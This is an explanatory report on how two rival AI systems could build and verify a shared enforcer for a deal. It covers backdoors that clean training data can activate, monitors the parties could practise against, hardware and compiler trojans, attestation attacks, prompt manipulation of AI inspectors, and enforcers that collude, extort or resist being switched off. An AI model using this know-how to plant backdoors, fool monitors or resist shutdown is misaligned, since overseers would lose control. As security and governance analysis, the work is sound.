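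The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But A and B would be in much the same position as Claude. If they agree on a monitor, both know how it works and can practise against it in private. B could keep its own monitor secret and reject data without explanation, but A could not tell an honest rejection from an attempt to shape the enforcer in B's favour.

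### Training data from both parties

If A and B each supply half of the training data, B can't count on its honest examples to dilute anything harmful in A's. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can instead activate a hidden backdoor.

In the main experiment of one study, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. They trained a second copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, on these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 number lists for other users, which the model had written without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training for just as many steps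 on only the original 5,000 lists still produced no German, so the extra training time was not the cause.

The researchers explain this with a simple statistical model. In the first set of lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always appear together, so the data do not show which of them goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, the more prominent feature, and ordinary questions do not involve that task. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. With constants chosen for illustration, the model learns about 3 percent of the German habit without clean data and 76 percent with 100,000 clean lists. The researchers treat this account as a hypothesis, and it does not cover every case. One of their models, for example, learned the habit from a large enough set of poisoned lists alone.

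The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on a task's scoring, along with an instruction asking for it. When they tested the model with the same instruction, 6.7 percent of its answers to other questions were misaligned, up from 4.3 percent before training. When clean examples made up 80 percent of the data, the figure rose to 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary instruction it was only 4.5 percent, so a routine test would have missed the change.

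As a precaution, B might train a small test model on A's data alone and find nothing wrong, but B's own honest examples could still complete the backdoor once the two datasets are combined. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would be better, though B would still need to guess what triggers the behaviour. A close guess may be enough to raise suspicion. In the cheating experiment, an instruction similar to the trigger, which the model had never seen, produced misaligned answers 9.5 percent of the time.

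It is unclear how often clean data would have this effect in practice. The language-model experiments used two small models and data that the researchers built for the purpose. Clarke and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples nearly eliminated a hidden preference. In another experiment they cite, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean data. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that its attack depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their absolute number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. B's data could therefore weaken A's backdoor, strengthen it or make no difference, and B may not know which in advance.

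Removing the trigger is more promising. When Clarke and colleagues took the names out of every example in nine versions of the German experiment, the German answers disappeared in all nine. They suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where data came from, but they have not tested this as a defence. An enforcer has to tell the parties apart, but A and B could use labels that they reassign at random in each case. They could also present every dispute twice, with the roles swapped, and reject any ruling that changes. These steps would stop a bias from attaching to A's name, but a backdoor could still respond to something else that A controls, such as an unusual pattern in its logs.

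### Repeating the training

A and B could each run the full training on their own machines and compare the resulting weights. If every number matches, the weights came from the agreed code and data, and neither party altered them afterwards. If the parties also save the weights at regular intervals, they can find the interval in which the two runs diverged and repeat only that part.

To repeat the training exactly, A and B would have to fix the order of operations and use hardware that rounds the same way. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and small differences can grow over a long training run. A and B would also pay for the training twice, which two owners of data centres might find acceptable.

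Matching weights don't show whether the data were clean, because both runs would reproduce the same backdoor. A could also plant a backdoor through the random numbers that start and steer training. In one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer follows the agreed method on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. If B repeated the training with A's random numbers, it would get A's backdoor. To prevent this, A and B could each choose a number and send the other a sealed version, then reveal both numbers and combine them. As long as one of them chose at random, neither could steer the result.

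Repetition also gives each party a complete copy of the enforcer. Either party could privately search its copy for an argument or a form of evidence that sways the enforcer, much as Claude practised against the monitor. Even an enforcer without a planted backdoor may have such weaknesses. The parties could reduce the problem by training the enforcer further under joint control after comparing the weights, but they could not check that last stage in the same way.

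### A verified core around an untrusted model

A and B could limit what the network can do instead of trying to make all of it trustworthy. The network would study the evidence and recommend a ruling, and a small, formally verified program would decide whether to carry it out. Ciliberto and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, the Airlock, which blocks any action that lacks a valid proof. In the data-centre deal, the small program could cap each penalty and refuse to act without signed records from at least two sensors.

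A core of this kind is better at preventing wrongful punishment than at ensuring that the enforcer punishes a real breach. A penalty *F* deters cheating only if *dF* is more than 2, where *d* is the probability that the enforcer detects a breach. If A can trigger a backdoor that makes the network output "no breach", then *d* is zero for A and no penalty is large enough. If penalties are capped, a lower cap means that the enforcer has to catch a larger share of breaches to deter cheating.

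The parties could have the core automatically impose a standard penalty whenever the sensors show a clear breach, and leave only ambiguous cases to the network. A backdoor would then protect A only in the ambiguous cases. The benefit depends on how many serious breaches A and B can define in advance, so the specification gap limits this approach too. It may work well for breaches that sensors can record directly, such as a seizure of machines, and poorly for slow sabotage that looks like ordinary business.

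### Voting among several enforcers

A and B could also commission several enforcers from separate builders and follow the majority. As with a vote among copies of a stored AI, the benefit depends on whether the enforcers have the same flaws. The table shows the chance that most of the enforcers contain a backdoor favouring A, if each has a 10 percent chance of containing one. In the middle column, one shared flaw has a 5 percent chance of affecting every enforcer, and separate flaws bring each enforcer's total risk to 10 percent.

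| Number of enforcers | Flaws fully independent | Half of the risk shared | Flaws fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |

When half of the risk is shared, five enforcers do little better than three, and adding more cannot bring the risk below 5 percent.

Separate builders can easily end up with the same flaws if they use the same data. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained models from two companies, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and received an obsolete bird name. At most 10 percent of the models' answers to Michael then sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names, the share rose to 72 percent for Qwen and 77 percent for Gemma. Using different models does prevent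 some flaws from spreading. Earlier research found that a model picks up hidden traits from number lists written by another model only when both have the same starting point.

Voting also protects less when the parties build their own enforcers. Suppose A builds one enforcer, B builds another and a neutral builder supplies the third. If A's enforcer always sides with A and B's always sides with B, the neutral one decides every case, and the risk is back at 10 percent. Requiring all three to agree before punishing anyone would make matters worse, because a cheat's own enforcer could always block the penalty. Adding two more neutral enforcers reduces the risk to 2.8 percent if the neutral builders' flaws are independent. The risk would be the same with the three neutral enforcers alone, so the ones A and B build add no protection.

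## Checking the hardware and the building process

Even a flawless proof covers only the code that A and B have read, and the machine that enforces their deal may be running different code. A could cheat at any stage of building and running that machine: designing the chip, manufacturing it, translating the code into instructions for it, loading those instructions, or protecting the machine while it runs.

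| Stage | What A could change | What B could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Add a small circuit that switches off a check when a rare input arrives | Read the whole design, or insist on a chip simple enough to read |
| Fabrication | Alter a few transistors in some or all of the chips | Take some chips apart and compare them with the design |
| Compiling | Use a compiler that inserts extra instructions | Compile again with an unrelated compiler |
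| Loading | Load a different program from the one B approved | Watch the loading, or ask for attestation |
| Operation | Swap the machine, or feed it false sensor readings | Guard it with cameras, seals and inspectors |

A flaw at an early stage can defeat later checks. B may compile the right code and watch someone load it, but an altered chip can still run it incorrectly.

For modern chips, fabrication is the hardest stage to check. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack, Trager and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025). An inspector could photograph each layer and strip it off to reach the next, but the chip would be unusable afterwards, and there is no known way to prove that a second chip is identical to it. The parties could avoid this by watching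 the chips being made, but the leading manufacturers would then have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets.

Even inspection under a microscope may miss a hidden flaw in a chip. Researchers have built such flaws into chips by changing only the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts, which adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged. In the 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers these flaws nearly impossible to detect.

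### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Compiling looks easier to check, because B can read the compiler's source code. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why that isn't enough. His trick had three steps:

1. Thompson changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program.
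2. He made a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once and then deleted both changes from the source code.

After that, the source code of the login program and of the compiler was clean, but every compiler built with the corrupted one was corrupted too. Recompiling from clean source doesn't help if the only compiler available is corrupted. In the same way, a compiler from A could recognise the part of the enforcer that imposes penalties and add an exemption for A, and the proof about the enforcer's source code would still be correct.

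David Wheeler published a reply in 2005 and developed it in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose A supplies a compiler as source code, S, and as a finished program, X, which A says it produced by having the compiler compile itself. B finds an unrelated compiler, T, and uses it as follows:

1. B compiles S with T. The resulting program differs from X bit by bit, because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave exactly as S specifies.
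2. B uses that new program to compile S again.
3. B compares the second result with X. Each should be what a compiler that behaves as S specifies produces from S, so they should match to the last bit.

If X contains Thompson's trick and T does not, the two will differ. The test needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler applied it successfully to GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and it also detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

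The method suits rivals because each can use its own private compiler, as with proof checkers, instead of agreeing on one that both trust. T can be slow, and can even contain a backdoor, as long as the backdoor does not affect this test. But a match proves only that X corresponds to S. B still has to verify S and to trust the chip in the computer that runs the test.

### Measuring devices for nuclear weapons

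Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem for more than thirty years. A country that dismantles nuclear warheads may want to prove to foreign inspectors that a sealed container holds one. The radiation from the container could show this, but a detailed reading would also reveal secrets about the design. Researchers therefore developed the information barrier, a device that takes the reading and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host needs to know that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspectors need to know that the host has not hidden a switch in it that produces a false pass. Either concern is fairly easy to address alone, but addressing both is hard because each side wants to be the last to handle the device.

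Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Their first prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material. A later one measured gamma radiation from plutonium and reported only whether the ratio of two isotopes was above an agreed threshold. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team tested it in 2012 on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. To find out which version would be easier to check, the team wrote the software both in a high-level language, which needs a compiler, and in assembly code, which is much closer to the chip's own instructions.

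The barrier worked in the laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Both sides would have to do a great deal of work to authenticate the equipment and then keep track of it at all times. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site standing in for a weapons facility, and the hosts refused for security reasons to describe how the containers were made. The inspectors could not judge whether the hosts might fool the detector, so even a perfect device would have left them unsure. Britain and Norway are also allies, and rivals would probably disclose less.

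In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) reviewed three decades of such projects and found no system that satisfied both host and inspector, which they blamed on a lack of trust in the electronics. Some of the earlier devices ran on ordinary PC processors, and one used Windows XP.

Their prototype used an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has only 4,237 transistors, which leaves very little room to hide anything. Hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors. It is also implausible that the chip's makers planted a flaw in the 1970s to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed.

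The old computer was powerful enough. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt-60 source 150 times, then added a weak caesium-137 source and measured the two together 150 times. Each measurement took two to three minutes, and a simple statistical test clearly separated the two groups. They had not yet shown how an inspector would confirm that a particular chip was a genuine 6502 and not a modern imitation, but they suggested X-raying it or establishing its age.

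In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues went further and built a device with no digital chips or software. It has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or test individually, and the sensitive raw signal passes through only 15 of them. The device sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within agreed time windows. Because different isotopes absorb neutrons of different speeds, the counts distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam keeps inspectors from working out the object's exact composition.

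Someone could still substitute a part in the factory or during shipping. Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how to certify the parts, and they leave open how to check the detector, the power supply and the cables. An enforcer that has to weigh complicated evidence could not run on 500 parts, but devices this simple might serve as its sensors or as the small core that decides whether to carry out a penalty.

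### Choosing one unit at random

Inspectors can learn a lot about a device by taking it apart, but the host will not trust it afterwards. *Random selection as a confidence building tool* addresses a related problem, which is that instruments the host controls protect its secrets but give inspectors little reason to believe the results. One solution is to build many identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which unit to use and which to take home and dismantle.

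Suppose A builds 20 units of the enforcer's hardware. B dismantles 10 chosen at random, and the parties use one of the other 10, also chosen at random. If A has altered one unit, it has a 1 in 2 chance of escaping inspection and then a 1 in 10 chance of being picked, so the overall chance that it goes into use is 1 in 20. A does no better by altering more units, assuming that B always recognises an altered unit when it dismantles one.

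| Units A alters | Chance that B finds none of them | Chance that an altered unit goes into use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 24% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 11% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Suppose the deal collapses if B finds an altered unit, leaving A with 1. If the altered unit goes into use, A can break the deal and get 5. Otherwise the deal goes ahead and A gets 3. If A alters one unit, its expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.1, less than the 3 it gets by building all the units honestly.

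The method fails when the flaw is in the shared design. All 20 units then have the flaw, including the one in use, and every unit B takes apart matches the design. Building 200 units would not help. B has to check the design separately, which is much easier for a 6502 than for a modern processor. *Authentication Procedures*, a paper by an American working group, lists random selection as only one of several checks, along with performance tests of the equipment and reviews of its documents, software and hardware.

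Random selection is also weak when the parties need many units and one bad unit can do harm. If the enforcer needed all 10 of the units that B left intact, a single altered unit would have a 1 in 2 chance of being included. Harack and colleagues warn of this problem in AI data centres, where one altered chip inside a secure group might expose everything the group processes.

### Checking a data centre without a shared chip

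Suppose B wants to check what A runs in its data centre, and A wants to keep its data secret. Cankaya concludes from the nuclear record that rivals should not try to build a complex chip that both can trust. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own computers, and the only parts both must trust are simple ones with no digital logic.

1. B installs a network tap, a device that copies the traffic between A's servers and the outside world. The tap turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the original changes but does not reveal the original. B receives only the hashes.
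2. An optical splitter sends A a copy of everything that leaves the tap. A calculates the hashes itself and can see whether the tap has sent anything else.
3. A stores the original data. Later, B picks some of the hashes at random, and A has to supply the data behind them to a sealed room inside the data centre. If the data are missing or don't match their hash, A has failed the check.
4. Computers that belong to A, B and a third party repeat the computation in the sealed room and check whether it followed the agreed rules. The room releases a short verdict only if all of them agree.

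The simplest splitter is made of fused glass fibres, and either party can examine it under a microscope. B's equipment might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light signals. To prevent this, A's equipment receives each signal and resends it in a standard form, and another splitter lets B confirm that A has not changed the content.

The sealed room needs fast chips to repeat A's computations, but B doesn't have to trust them. A small computer that B does trust sends the fast chips the inputs but not the answer A claimed, so a corrupted chip can't just return that answer. As with repeated training, the results match only if the rounding matches, so A would record details that affect rounding, such as the type of chip and how many requests it processed together.

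B needs few checks. If a share *p* of A's computations breaks the rules and B checks *n* of them at random, B finds at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1 percent of A's computations break the rules, 300 checks give B a 95 percent chance of catching A. If 0.1 percent do, B needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. A larger data centre does not require more checks, but its operator can hide more violations because the same percentage covers more computations. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 percent of those is 17 million requests.

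Random checks also miss anything that bypasses the tap. A might run a secret program and send out the results by radio or along the power cables. Cankaya thinks reducing such leaks to a trickle is much more realistic than stopping them completely. A trickle may be too slow for a large secret operation, but the sealed room needs a stricter standard, because leaking even a few bits of A's secrets to B could matter.

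### What the checks cost

Cankaya hopes the whole system will cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, but these figures are targets, not measurements. Better figures exist for zero-knowledge proofs, which could replace the sealed room. They let A prove mathematically that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model or the data.

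One system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The same chip can perform the pass in under a second. Proving every computation would be impractical at that speed, but proving a random sample is feasible. Cankaya calculates that 100 of the 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, B could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of A's computations broke the rules. If proving time continues to grow as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests, a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs.

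These proofs use whole numbers, so they do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of ordinary AI chips. But they are improving. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

### Attestation and its weaknesses

Harack and colleagues instead propose putting simple verification devices in data centres and using a separate data centre, which both sides have checked, to analyse sensitive data without revealing them. They think a serious effort could make this work within a few years. Their plan makes more use of attestation, which Cankaya does not want to rely on alone.

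Attestation requires a chip with a built-in secret key. When a program loads, the chip calculates a hash of the code and signs it with the key. B checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved code. B can therefore check the loading stage remotely.

The method depends on keeping the key secret, because anyone who obtains a copy can sign a false statement about any program. B therefore has to trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer and whoever manages the keys. A rival that owns the building also has plenty of time to attack the chip physically, and current products offer limited protection against that. Nvidia, for example, did not intend the version on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in 2025, recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel servers using less than $1,000 of equipment.

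B could make tampering harder by sending the chip a fresh mathematical challenge every few seconds. If A took the chip away to work on it, the replies would stop. But AI chips often break down on their own, so a missing reply does not prove that A has cheated. The challenges are also useless if A has already copied the key. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestation from inside a data centre controlled by a hostile state is probably not enough by itself. Outside measurements, such as the centre's power use, would give B evidence that doesn't depend on the key.

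Even a truthful attestation covers only the code the chip loaded. B would also need to know that the enforcer's sensors give it accurate readings and that A has no undeclared machines elsewhere.

### When one inspector is more capable

If A is much more capable than B, the most useful hardware checks are simple comparisons because, like proofs, they are easy for B to verify. B can see whether two hashes differ or whether a repeated computation gives a different result. Wheeler's test also works by comparison.

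Inspections that depend on noticing something odd are much less reliable. In the example with 20 units, suppose A hides its alterations so well that B recognises an altered unit only 10 percent of the time. If A alters all 20, the unit in use is certain to be altered, and B's ten inspections will find nothing 35 percent of the time. A therefore has a 35 percent chance of success, compared with 5 percent when B recognises every altered unit. A can also build a copy of the whole inspection system and practise against it in secret, although a real attack would have to defeat every layer of protection at once.

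Cankaya's design assumes that each side has computers it can trust, which for a state would mean computers with domestically made chips. Two AIs, however, might both depend on the same few manufacturers. If A is also better at breaking into computers, B cannot be sure that it can trust its own machines in the sealed room. Old chips could help, because a processor made before A existed cannot contain a backdoor that A designed. A would have to replace it with a fake, and B could make that harder by buying old computers from many unrelated sellers. Such machines are far too slow to repeat an AI's computations, but they could compare hashes.

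Some checks also require judgment, such as whether a program that A ran was preparing an attack. B could give this work to an AI inspector in the sealed room, but the inspector would have to read material that A wrote, which might contain instructions meant to manipulate it. Cankaya lists this as an unsolved problem. It is also unclear whether AI inspectors will improve as quickly as the systems they inspect. Limiting the inspector to a few possible answers reduces what it can leak to B, but A might still trick it into giving the wrong one.

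Seals, cables and splitters need physical inspection too, and an AI would have to send robots or people to do it. A could try to hack the robots or bribe the people. Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people from different backgrounds who watch each other.

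## How much power the enforcer needs, and what keeps it honest

Even if every check succeeds, and A and B know exactly what their enforcer is and what it runs on, they still have to decide how powerful to make it. It needs enough power to stop a breach, but with too much it could take everything that both of them own.

### A simple model of strength

As a rough illustration, suppose A, B and the enforcer have strengths *a*, *b* and *e*, allies' strengths add up, and the larger total always wins. Suppose also that A is stronger than B. If A breaks the deal, the enforcer and B together must outweigh A, so *e* must be greater than *a* − *b*. If B breaks it, A can win without help. *e* must also be less than *a* + *b*, or the enforcer could rule both parties.

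| Strengths of A and B | The enforcer needs more than | and less than |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 100 |
| 80 and 20 | 60 | 100 |
| 95 and 5 | 90 | 100 |

The range is always 2*b* wide, so the weaker B is, the less room there is for error. If A appears to have a strength of 80 and B has 20, an enforcer with 65 looks sufficient, because it and B together have 85. But if A has hidden another 10, it has 90 and wins.

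A and B must also supply the enforcer's strength. If each hands over the same share of its own strength, that share must be between a sixth and a half when they start with 60 and 40, and between three eighths and a half when they start with 80 and 20. A very unequal pair therefore has to give up nearly half of its strength to give the weaker party any protection.

Adding strengths can mislead, because it assumes that B and the enforcer fight side by side. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued during the First World War that a force's fighting strength can grow with the square of its size. Under that rule, if A has 60 and B has 40, and A can fight B first and the enforcer afterwards, the enforcer needs about 45 instead of 20. If the enforcer can also fight A and B separately, it can beat both with about 72 instead of 100. When A has 80 and B has 20, the gap between these two limits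 narrows, with the lower at about 77 and the upper at about 82.

Timing also matters, because if A seizes all of B's strength before the enforcer reacts, A has 100, and no enforcer below the upper limit can outweigh it. A single number also can't distinguish between kinds of power. If A is good enough at hacking to take over the enforcer, *e* counts toward A's strength. In other cases the model overstates the power needed, since the enforcer doesn't have to defeat A if it can make A lose more from a breach than A would gain.

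### Collusion and extortion

Inside the permitted range, any two of the three can overpower the third. This lets the enforcer protect B from A, but it also lets the enforcer join either party to rob the other. No choice of *e* removes this danger, because the enforcer can protect B only if the two of them together are strong enough to overpower A.

The upper limit on the enforcer's power protects the parties only if they resist together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the policing of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind, one that is harder to solve when citizens differ. Suppose A has 60 units of power, B has 40 and the enforcer has 50. If the enforcer attacks B and offers A part of the proceeds, A may stand aside, and B would then lose because it is weaker than the enforcer.

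B would be safe from the enforcer without A's help only if *e* were below 40. An enforcer between 20 and 40 would meet that condition and still be strong enough to protect B from A. If A's strength were 80 and B's were 20, no enforcer could do both, because it would have to be above 60 to restrain A and below 20 to be harmless to B. In this model, an enforcer weaker than both parties can work only if A is less than twice as strong as B.

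An enforcer can also profit without attacking anyone. In the data-centre deal, A gets 3 if both parties keep the deal and 5 if only A breaks it, so A would pay the enforcer up to 2 to ignore the breach. The breach would reduce B's payoff from 3 to 0, so B would pay up to 3 to prevent it. B can outbid A, but only by paying at least 2, which leaves it with at most 1, the same as it would get with no deal. If the enforcer also threatens to let B break the deal, it can collect 2 from each party, which is the entire gain from cooperation.

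### What economists know about guarding the guards

Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, distinguishes the legal game, in which players make only permitted moves, from the true game, in which they can also cheat. Enforcement succeeds when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. But a guard can cheat too, which seems to require a second guard, then a third, without end.

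Hurwicz argues that this chain can stop. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. Some guards have values that rule out corruption. Voters can dismiss officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates, and ambitious officials may expose corruption to advance their own careers. Hurwicz gives these as examples of how enforcement can work and does not claim that it always will.

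In *On Modes of Economic Governance* (2001), the economist Avinash Dixit studies enforcers whose only motive is money. He takes an example from Diego Gambetta's research on the Sicilian mafia. A cattle breeder and a butcher each expect the other to cheat, so both pay a man called Peppe a percentage of the deal. Peppe charges 2 percent for information about the other side and more when he also guarantees quality and payment.

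In Dixit's model, traders from two large populations meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. The same pair rarely meets again, and there are no courts. A single intermediary deals with all of them round after round and either sells information about past cheating or punishes anyone who cheats one of its customers.

An intermediary that sells information can threaten to report an honest customer as a cheat unless the customer pays the fee again, but it then loses that customer for good. If serving the customer costs almost nothing, extortion is unprofitable as long as the chance of another round, discounted for impatience, is above one half. If serving the customer costs half the fee, that chance has to be above two thirds.

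An enforcer that punishes cheats may instead be tempted to take a bribe from one side and let it cheat the other. Dixit shows that the enforcer must earn a minimum fee to stay honest. With an 80 percent chance of another round, its future fees are worth four times one round's fee. If A would pay a bribe of 2 to cheat B, B must pay a fee of at least 0.5 per round to make taking the bribe unprofitable. If punishing A would have cost the enforcer 1, letting A cheat saves that cost too, and the minimum fee rises to 0.75.

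These are the most favourable figures, because customers in the model can't tell betrayal from bad luck. A few traders cheat whatever the enforcer does. To keep the enforcer honest, customers must sometimes abandon one that has done nothing wrong.

Dixit also finds that an enforcer can take more than it contributes and become a "parasite". Suppose honest trade is worth 3 to each trader and mutual cheating is worth 1, so enforcement adds 2. Partners could freely cheat a trader who refused to pay the enforcer, but that trader would not dare cheat them. It would do better to stop trading and get 0, so the enforcer can charge almost 3.

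If the enforcer can punish only its own customers, the most it can charge falls to 2, because a trader who refuses to pay can go back to ordinary mutual cheating. A and B could copy this limit by giving their enforcer authority only over parties still in the deal, but A could then leave the deal and attack.

The comparison with A and B is weaker because Dixit's customers can walk away, and the intermediary has many others whose fees it wants to keep. An enforcer with only two customers might help one of them take everything and keep a share for itself. It would have more to lose if it served many pairs of AIs, as long as the other pairs could find out about the betrayal.

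### Why an enforcer would bother to punish

An enforcer that is honest in every other way might still fail to punish a strong party, because doing so takes resources and is risky. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, model an enforcer that benefits when the people it polices cooperate with each other. If it ever fails to punish a cheat, everyone permanently stops cooperating. The enforcer will therefore punish as long as doing so hurts it no more than losing that future cooperation would.

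Suppose the enforcer gains 0.5 per round from each of two cooperating parties, and the chance of another round is 80 percent. Its future gains are worth 4, so it will give up as much as 4 to punish a breach. If the parties permanently halved their cooperation after a breach, it would give up at most 2.

When punishment is efficient, meaning that it harms the cheat at least as much as it harms the enforcer, the best arrangement is one harsh punishment followed by an immediate return to normal cooperation. If the others also cooperated less after the breach, the cheat would lose more, but the enforcer would have less reason to punish. When punishment is less efficient, some loss of cooperation can help. If their enforcer can punish efficiently, A and B therefore have a reason to resume the deal as soon as it has punished the guilty party.

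The result depends on the enforcer needing something that only continued cooperation provides. An AI with its own chips and power supply may not need anything like that. A and B could keep it dependent by supplying electricity or spare parts in small amounts, but either could then cut off its supply just before breaking the deal.

The threat also works only if the parties notice the enforcer's failure. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's simplest results assume that everyone sees all past behaviour, though some extend to players who see less. They argue that the same threat would deter an enforcer from robbing the people it protects if robbery is as visible as a failure to punish. But an enforcer that stole a little of each party's computing power might go unnoticed for a long time.

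### An enforcer with no goals beyond the deal

A and B could instead try to build an enforcer that wants nothing for itself, so it would have no use for a bribe or an extorted fee. Hurwicz calls such a human guard an "intervenor", someone whose values rule out corruption and who has the power to influence others. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI systems could come closer to this ideal than people, who nearly always have other desires, such as survival and status.

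An enforcer that cares only about preventing breaches can still be dangerous. The surest way to prevent them may be to disarm both parties. The enforcer also has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot prevent breaches once it is off. A and B would have to make it care about the limits on its power as much as about the deal.

This safeguard also weakens the ones that depend on the enforcer's self-interest. If A and B have misjudged the goals of an enforcer that doesn't care about fees, they can't control it by threatening to stop paying.

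### Off-switches and shared keys

An off-switch limits the harm from a bad enforcer, but whoever controls it can escape the deal. If A alone holds the switch, A can turn the enforcer off and attack B with 60 against B's 40. A can do the same if either party can use the switch alone. If both must agree, and the enforcer has secretly sided with A, A can refuse to turn it off.

If the enforcer kept running for 30 days after A pressed the switch, B would have a month to prepare, but a corrupt enforcer would also have another month to do damage. An enforcer that has copied itself elsewhere may keep running no matter who presses the switch.

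Shared keys spread control more widely. Cryptographers can split a key into five shares so that any three are enough to use it, while two reveal nothing about it. Suppose A, B and three neutral holders each hold one share, and the enforcer can use force only after enough of them agree. The table assumes that each neutral holder has an independent 10 percent chance of siding with A.

| Shares needed | Chance that A can misuse the enforcer | Chance that A can block a deserved penalty |
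|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring more key shares makes misuse harder but makes it easier for A to escape punishment. Holders also need time to examine the evidence, and a cyberattack might be over before they answer. If they approve some responses in advance, the keys no longer protect against misuse of those responses.

Shared keys can work even if the enforcer's goals are bad, as long as it cannot break the lock or manipulate the people or machines that hold the shares. The lock doesn't help if the enforcer already controls weapons that work without the key.

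### Several enforcers and an expiry date

Hurwicz imagines three guards in a circle. The first watches a treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. The circle needs no fourth guard, but Hurwicz assumes that being watched is enough to make a guard honest. The arrangement would fail if all three guards agreed to split the treasure.

In the strength model, dividing power between enforcers means they need more total strength. Suppose three equal enforcers share a total strength of *e* and one of them joins A. The other two and B must then outweigh A and the traitor. If A has strength 60 and B has 40, *e* has to be above 60 instead of 20. If A has 80 and B has 20, *e* has to be above 180, far over the limit of 100. Six equal enforcers could withstand one traitor with those strengths, but only if their total strength were between 90 and 100.

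Human societies have also divided power to restrain those who hold it. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1995) credits federalism with helping to protect markets from state confiscation in England and the United States. Governments in a federal system have different leaders and supporters, but copies of one AI may share the same goals and collude easily. Using enforcers from separate builders would reduce that risk.

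An expiry date limits how long a bad enforcer can stay in power, but it also gives an enforcer that works for a reward a reason to cheat at the end. Dixit's enforcer stays honest because it expects future fees, and in the last round there are none. If the parties foresee betrayal in that round, they will refuse to pay for enforcement in it. The round before then becomes the last one with a fee, so the enforcer has no reason to stay honest in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

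Closing the enforcer at a random time avoids a known last round. If it has a 2 percent chance of closing each month, it lasts 50 months on average, and there is always a 98 percent chance of another month. But when it closes, B loses its protection without warning. An enforcer with its own goals may also refuse to close, so the parties still need a way to remove it.

### Keeping the enforcer's goals from drifting

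An enforcer that starts out loyal might later change. *AGI and Lock-in* explains that error-correcting codes can keep stored data intact almost indefinitely, but can't prevent changes that come from learning. In people, values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's goals are spread out in the same way, new experience could shift them. The meaning of a term can shift too. An enforcer that learned what a "data centre" is from today's buildings might have to decide whether the word covers a swarm of satellites.

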